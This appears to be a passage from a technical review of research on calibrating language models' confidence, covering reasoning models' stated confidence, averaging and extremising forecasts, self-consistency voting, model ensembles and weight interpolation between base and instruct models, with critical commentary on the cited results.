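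Reasoning models often raise an alternative answer, reject it and go back to check an earlier step. Yoon and colleagues tested whether this makes their stated confidence better calibrated. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruct models built on the same four underlying models, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Every model reasoned about the question, assessed its own confidence and chose one of ten labelled levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

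They report that the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their full results show this in only 32, because one reasoning model's ECE on a set of mathematics questions was slightly higher than its counterpart's (0.105 against 0.094). Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures on all six sets. This looks like a copying error, so one model's real results are probably missing.

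The size of the benefit depends on how the models state their confidence. The table shows results on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, when the models choose from the ten labelled levels and when they give a number between 0 and 1. In each cell, the instruct model comes first and the reasoning model second.

| Models | ECE, ten levels | AUROC, ten levels | ECE, plain number | AUROC, plain number |
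|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

When the models chose from ten confidence levels, the reasoning models had lower ECE than their counterparts, although they were 3 to 7 points less accurate on these questions. Their mean confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, was about 7 to 13 points lower. When the models gave confidence as a plain number, two of the three reasoning models had higher ECE than their counterparts, but AUROC rose by 0.08 to 0.15. Yoon and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across formats, but here that is true only of discrimination, not calibration.

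The models in each pair also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because the same weights can answer with or without long reasoning. When it stated its confidence as a phrase, a format whose reported figures aren't duplicates, thinking mode reduced ECE on NonambigQA from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710. Yoon and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results don't show how far reasoning restores the calibration lost in post-training.

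### Which parts of the reasoning matter?

Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at each tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' stated confidence generally became more accurate as they wrote more, while the instruct models' confidence mostly showed no trend or became less accurate. Some of the reasoning models' improvement may be due to inaccurate confidence at the start, since they seldom have to answer before reasoning.

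A more informative test removed parts of the reasoning that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written. In one version, GPT-4.1 deleted or paraphrased expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it kept only the steps that led directly to the final answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then read the edited text and stated its confidence.

| Reasoning | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
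|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Reasoning that only supported the answer left ECE about as high as no reasoning, much like Koriat and colleagues' result for people who wrote a supporting reason. Accuracy hardly changed between the original and edited versions, so it can't explain the difference. Explicitly assessing confidence mattered much less, which is consistent with the small effect of Damani and colleagues' prompt.

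However, removing the alternatives also removes many expressions of doubt. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the shortened reasoning omits all of the original's hedges, such as "I'm not 100% certain". Removing only such phrases raised ECE by 0.067 on both question sets, about half the increase from removing the alternatives. Part of the apparent benefit of considering alternatives may therefore come from hedged wording.

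The two edits had opposite effects on AUROC, which is better evidence that alternatives help discrimination. Without expressions of doubt, the model almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65% on TriviaQA, and its answers at 95% were usually right. GPT-4.1 did the rewriting and may have known many of the answers, so its wording could have revealed some of them.

Instruct models can learn this style from a prompt. Yoon and colleagues gave three instruct models a prompt containing three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on other trivia questions. ECE was lower than with the usual prompt in all six combinations of model and question set, and AUROC was higher in five. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.796. The examples contain both alternatives and hedges, so this experiment doesn't separate their effects either.

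Making reasoning models think longer by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration. The models also rarely stated a confidence below 55%, even on NonambigQA, where most of them got about half of the questions wrong.

### Why answer probabilities can still rise

These improvements apply to stated confidence. Reasoning can have the opposite effect on answer probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues found models that were almost certain of their choice once they had finished reasoning.

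The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model is asked who set up Athens' council of 500, and considers Solon and Pericles before settling on Cleisthenes. It will then almost certainly write "Cleisthenes" as its answer, however hesitant its reasoning was. But the earlier doubts are still in the text when the model states its confidence, and can lead it to write "Likely" instead of "Almost certain". Measuring confidence by the probability of the final answer misses those doubts.

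## Does averaging several answers or models help?

A person who looks for reasons why her answer is wrong may come up with a second answer, and the average of the two is often closer to the truth than the first. Averaging answers from several people often helps too, and developers have tried similar methods with models.

### Averaging people's estimates

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the truth is 150 and two people estimate 100 and 180, they are off by 50 and 30, but their average of 140 is off by only 10. If they estimate 100 and 130, both are too low, and their average is off by 35, the same as their average error. The error of the average is never larger than the average error of the estimates, and it is smaller when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth.

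A similar rule holds for probabilities scored with the Brier penalty. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity from Krogh and Vedelsby. If n forecasters give probabilities p_i with average p̄, and y is the outcome,

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average, while the penalty for their average forecast of 75% is 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 is the last term, which measures how far apart the forecasts are, so averaging doesn't help forecasters who always agree.

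One person can get some of this benefit by guessing twice. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. Averaging two guesses made in the same session helped about a tenth as much as averaging with another person's guess. Averaging two guesses made three weeks apart helped about a third as much as averaging with another person's, presumably because people had forgotten their first guess and drew on different knowledge.

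Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, found a quicker way to make the second guess different. They told people to assume their first estimate of a historical date was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate on that basis. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more than averaging two ordinary guesses. Both experiments measured errors in numerical estimates, so they don't show that people became better calibrated.

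### Why averages of probabilities can be too cautious

Suppose five forecasters each give an event an 80% chance. Their average is 80%, but the right probability depends on how much of their evidence they share. Evidence that moves a forecaster from even odds to 80% multiplies the odds by 4. If each forecaster has independent evidence this strong, the combined odds are 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9%. If all five have read the same article, the evidence counts only once and 80% is right.

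Extremising corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. One common version averages the forecasters' log odds and multiplies by a number d:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

For the five forecasters, d = 5 gives 99.9% and d = 1 gives 80%. Real forecasters usually share some of their evidence, so the best d lies in between. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed d = √3 ≈ 1.73, which gives about 92%.

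*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Baron and others that gives a second reason for extremising, which is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 98% can be at most 2 points too high but may be far too low, so random errors pull the average toward the middle.

For yes-or-no questions, extremising a single probability by a factor of d is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/d. Extremising by √3 means T ≈ 0.58, which raises confidence, while overconfident models need T above 1. Extremising therefore helps only if the average is underconfident. When all the forecasters are overconfident for the same reason, their average may be overconfident too, and extremising would then make the overconfidence worse.

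### Four ways to average with models

The machine versions differ in what they average and what they cost.

| Method | Cost of each answer | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | One response per sample | A way to group answers with the same meaning |
| Several prompts | At least one response per prompt | Reworded prompts |
| Several models or adapters | At least one response per model | Training or running every model |
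| Interpolated weights | One response | The weights from before and after post-training |

### Repeated samples from one model

Self-consistency draws several responses to a question and returns the most common answer. The share of responses that give this answer is the sampled confidence. Voting can improve accuracy, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K reported in the original work by Wang and others. The method works well when the right answer is the most likely one and the wrong answers are scattered.

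Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote over five responses is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote over 65 is right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested this with 64 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), voting lowered expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another.

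Extra samples don't correct the model's confidence either. If a model gives a wrong answer with 98% probability, ten samples will all be that answer 82% of the time. A thousand samples would only estimate the 98% more precisely. If fine-tuning has moved nearly all of a model's probability onto one wrong answer, sampling can't distinguish it from a right answer with the same probability.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 samples all agree with the model's wrong default answer. According to Althoubi, a measure of how much the samples differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting these errors, slightly worse than chance. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors where the samples varied.

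One can also estimate how many independent votes the samples are worth. If N votes have a correlation of ρ with each other, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for samples from the same model. At those correlations, ten samples are worth between 1.0 and 1.7 independent votes. Even at the lowest correlation, no number of samples could be worth more than 1/0.53 ≈ 1.9 votes.

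Reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with and without long reasoning, using the same weights in both modes and drawing eight samples per question. Two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions where fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so voting improved accuracy by about as much as it did without reasoning, relative to the room left for improvement.

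A fitted temperature can improve confidence estimated from sampled answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) applied one when generating the samples, which improved both calibration and discrimination and worked better than more complicated token-level corrections. In a two-answer example, T = 2.5 would reduce a wrong answer's probability from 98% to about 83%, so the samples would disagree more often. It would do the same to a right answer that started at 98%, so the temperature still couldn't separate the two.

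### Several prompts

Repeating one prompt can't reveal errors that the prompt itself causes. Althoubi describes an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the order of multiple-choice options reduced the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement between samples had come from an option's position in the list. Averaging over several orders or wordings should remove some of this false agreement, but it can't remove a misconception that appears under every prompt.

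The best recent evidence comes from robot-control models. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to reword each instruction in 20 ways, then averaged the robot-control model's confidence over them. Averaging gave lower calibration error than a single instruction on all three groups of tasks, and more wordings generally lowered it further. These models choose physical actions, so the result may not carry over to a chat model's answers. No recent test of prompt averaging on preference-tuned chat models seems to include temperature scaling.

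### Separately fine-tuned adapters

Training a large model several times takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train several small adapters on one set of frozen weights. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trained five adapters for each model, using different random seeds, and measured how much their answers differed. This reduces the compute needed for training, but each question still needs five responses.

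*C-LoRA* (2025) learns a distribution over adapters and draws ten from it, which avoids training each one separately. The experiments used LLaMA2-7B on six sets of common-sense questions. The temperature-scaling baseline, a single fixed adapter with a fitted temperature, had the best or second-best ECE on four of the six sets, between 2.9% and 6.3%. On those sets, averaging ten adapters seems to have had little advantage over temperature scaling, which takes much less computation. But temperature scaling raised ECE from 4.0% to 6.3% on one set of elementary science questions.

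Averaging adapters doesn't guarantee calibration when the subject changes. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tested C-LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B after training it on elementary science questions. Expected calibration error was 6.5% on those questions and 5.6–7.1% on two sets of school science questions, but 26% on chemistry and 30% on physics.

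The Llama-3.1 experiment began with pretrained weights, so it tests how to avoid overconfidence in new fine-tuning, not how to repair a preference-tuned model. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) started from instruct models and used temperature scaling and a group of three fine-tuned models as baselines. But versions trained from one instruct model all inherit its preference fine-tuning. If that training made the model highly confident in a wrong answer, all three versions are likely to repeat it.

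### Different models

Models from different companies are less likely to share the effects of one company's training. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses this to look for confident errors, working with five instruct models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

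Their method compares one model's responses with each other and with responses from the whole group. Suppose one model in a group of five always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, another gives the same answer, and the other three answer Canberra. If responses with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and others 0, the first model's disagreement with itself is 0, so ten samples from that model alone would show no uncertainty, but its disagreement with the group is 0.6.

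Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten responses from one model with ten from the five models, two from each. Disagreement with the group separated right answers from wrong ones better than disagreement among one model's own responses did, across ten kinds of task including trivia, translation and summarisation. Even among the 5% of answers where a model agreed with itself most, the models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones.

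This is the closest recent test of an ensemble of preference-tuned models, but its main measure was AUROC, not calibration error. It shows that other models can help identify an overconfident model's mistakes, but not that the resulting confidence matches accuracy. No one seems to have directly compared such an ensemble with a single preference-tuned model that uses a fitted temperature.

Combining different models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to do so, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least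 one model was right on 98.4%.

Adding more models can't overcome this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses equally accurate models whose errors depend partly on a shared random factor. If each model is right with probability a and the underlying correlation is ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt\rho}\right)$$

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would be wrong about 23% of the time. If the errors were independent, the rate would approach zero.

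Choosing models that differ helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles selected for diversity with others of similar ability. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On that benchmark, they also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 and left 5.5 more unanswered, so they avoided errors mostly by failing to agree.

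### Model crowds in forecasting

Recalibrating an average can improve forecasts more than averaging alone. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had a language model search the news and forecast each event ten times. Averaging the forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140. Extremising the average by √3 lowered it further to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging gave. Fitting the correction on a different set of questions lowered the score only to 0.1104.

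Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge toward 50% when they forecast, and suggest that RLHF is the likely cause. But they don't compare a model before and after RLHF, so their results show only that these forecasts were too cautious. Other researchers found the opposite problem, overconfidence, on exam questions.

Platt scaling, the correction that had worked best in the earlier system, did not work for a newer model. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 on questions released between May and July 2026. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, but Platt scaling raised it by 1.7%. Developers therefore need to check whether a model's forecasts are underconfident before they push them towards 0 or 1.

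Averaging forecasts from different models has had mixed results. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 94 events that happened after their training data ended, without letting them search. The mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Averaging log odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts, did worse still. The models were overconfident as a group, so extremising the average (moving it further from 50%) would have been a mistake.

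A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high forecast from any of those models lowered the combined forecast. Learned weights can exploit a model's consistent errors, but they require past questions with known outcomes, as temperature scaling does.

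Giving models different evidence may help more than adding another model that reads the same pages. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four models identical search results on prediction-market questions, and all four forecast less accurately than the market. Switching the search provider changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

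A few complementary models may be enough to match or beat a stronger single model. Peng and colleagues looked for pairs that could do this among 70 forecasters, in 16 comparison groups, some of which overlapped. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models, combined with learned weights, matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so some of the best pairs may have won partly by luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

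Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination on 113 questions had two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate alone, but excluding it worsened the score the most because its forecasts differed more from the others. The researchers chose the combination and measured its score on the same questions, so the exact gain is uncertain.

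### Interpolating weights

One can also average a model's weights from before and after post-training. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than the original. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested this on Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. In its simplest form, the new weights are

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

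so λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 is the instruct model. Hu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Their main results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Straight-line interpolation gave similar results, as did DARE-TIES, which drops some of the changes in the weights before combining them. None of these methods needs further training.

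The table compares the base model, an equal mixture (λ = 0.5) and the instruct model. Accuracy and ECE are measured on MMLU-Pro, and instruction following on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey requests such as a minimum length.

| Model | Accuracy: base → mixture → instruct | ECE: base → mixture → instruct | Instruction following: base → mixture → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 27.9% → 30.6% → 29.8% | 0.024 → 0.272 → 0.642 | 20.9% → 35.5% → 70.4% |
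| Gemma 3 (12B) | 42.4% → 44.1% → 39.8% | 0.024 → 0.265 → 0.533 | 19.4% → 47.5% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 49.4% → 51.9% → 47.8% | 0.037 → 0.219 → 0.478 | 20.3% → 51.9% → 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 28.7% → 29.0% → 28.1% | 0.055 → 0.113 → 0.33 | 22.7% → 24.8% → 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 32.1% → 36.4% → 32.8% | 0.044 → 0.122 → 0.469 | 20.9% → 39.4% → 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 43.6% → 45.5% → 43.1% | 0.063 → 0.148 → 0.451 | 29.4% → 51.4% → 71.4% |
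| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32.7% → 36.5% → 37.7% | 0.059 → 0.049 → 0.191 | 7.8% → 23.7% → 73.0% |

The equal mixture removed between half and three-quarters of the instruct model's expected calibration error (ECE), and for six of the seven models it was more accurate than both the base and instruct models. Most of the fall in ECE came from lower confidence. For Gemma 3 (12B), adding accuracy to ECE suggests that mean confidence fell from about 93% to 71%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The mixture was still badly overconfident, with an ECE about 11 times the base model's.

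The mixtures also lost much of what post-training had added, scoring 16 to 49 points lower than the instruct models on instruction following. Hu and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 as a simple default for accuracy, but a developer who wants a useful assistant would probably need a higher value. The next table shows more settings for Gemma 3 (12B). The mathematics column covers the hardest problems in a set of competition questions, and the last column shows scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, where higher is safer.

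| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Instruction following | Mathematics | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 32.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

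At λ = 0.9, the model kept nearly all of its instruction following and mathematical ability, and its ECE fell by about 0.10. But its safety score fell by 28 points, and that of Qwen2.5 (7B) fell by 25 points at the same setting, from 82.8 to 58.1. Even a small move toward the base model can therefore undo much of the safety training.

Hu and colleagues argue that this adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base models, and that no mixture is less safe than its base model. Their figures don't quite support the second claim. Every Qwen2.5 mixture had a lower ToxiGen score than the base model, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. For both models, mixtures also scored up to 2.6 points higher than the base model on a test of hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, but the mixtures are much less safe than the instruct model, which is the comparison that matters to someone using one.

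Interpolation did improve some things that recalibration can't. For Gemma 3 (12B), some mixtures gave more varied responses than the instruct model while remaining more useful than the base model. The best mixture was also better than either original model at predicting how groups of people answer survey questions, scoring 20.4 compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruct model.

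Like other comparisons of base and instruct models, the study doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, and it has no temperature-scaling baseline. Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labelled questions and can't improve accuracy or the text a model writes. But DACA fits a temperature using a base model instead of labels, and it leaves the model's instruction following and safety training intact. A fairer test would fit a temperature to both the instruct model and the mixtures, then compare them on the same questions.
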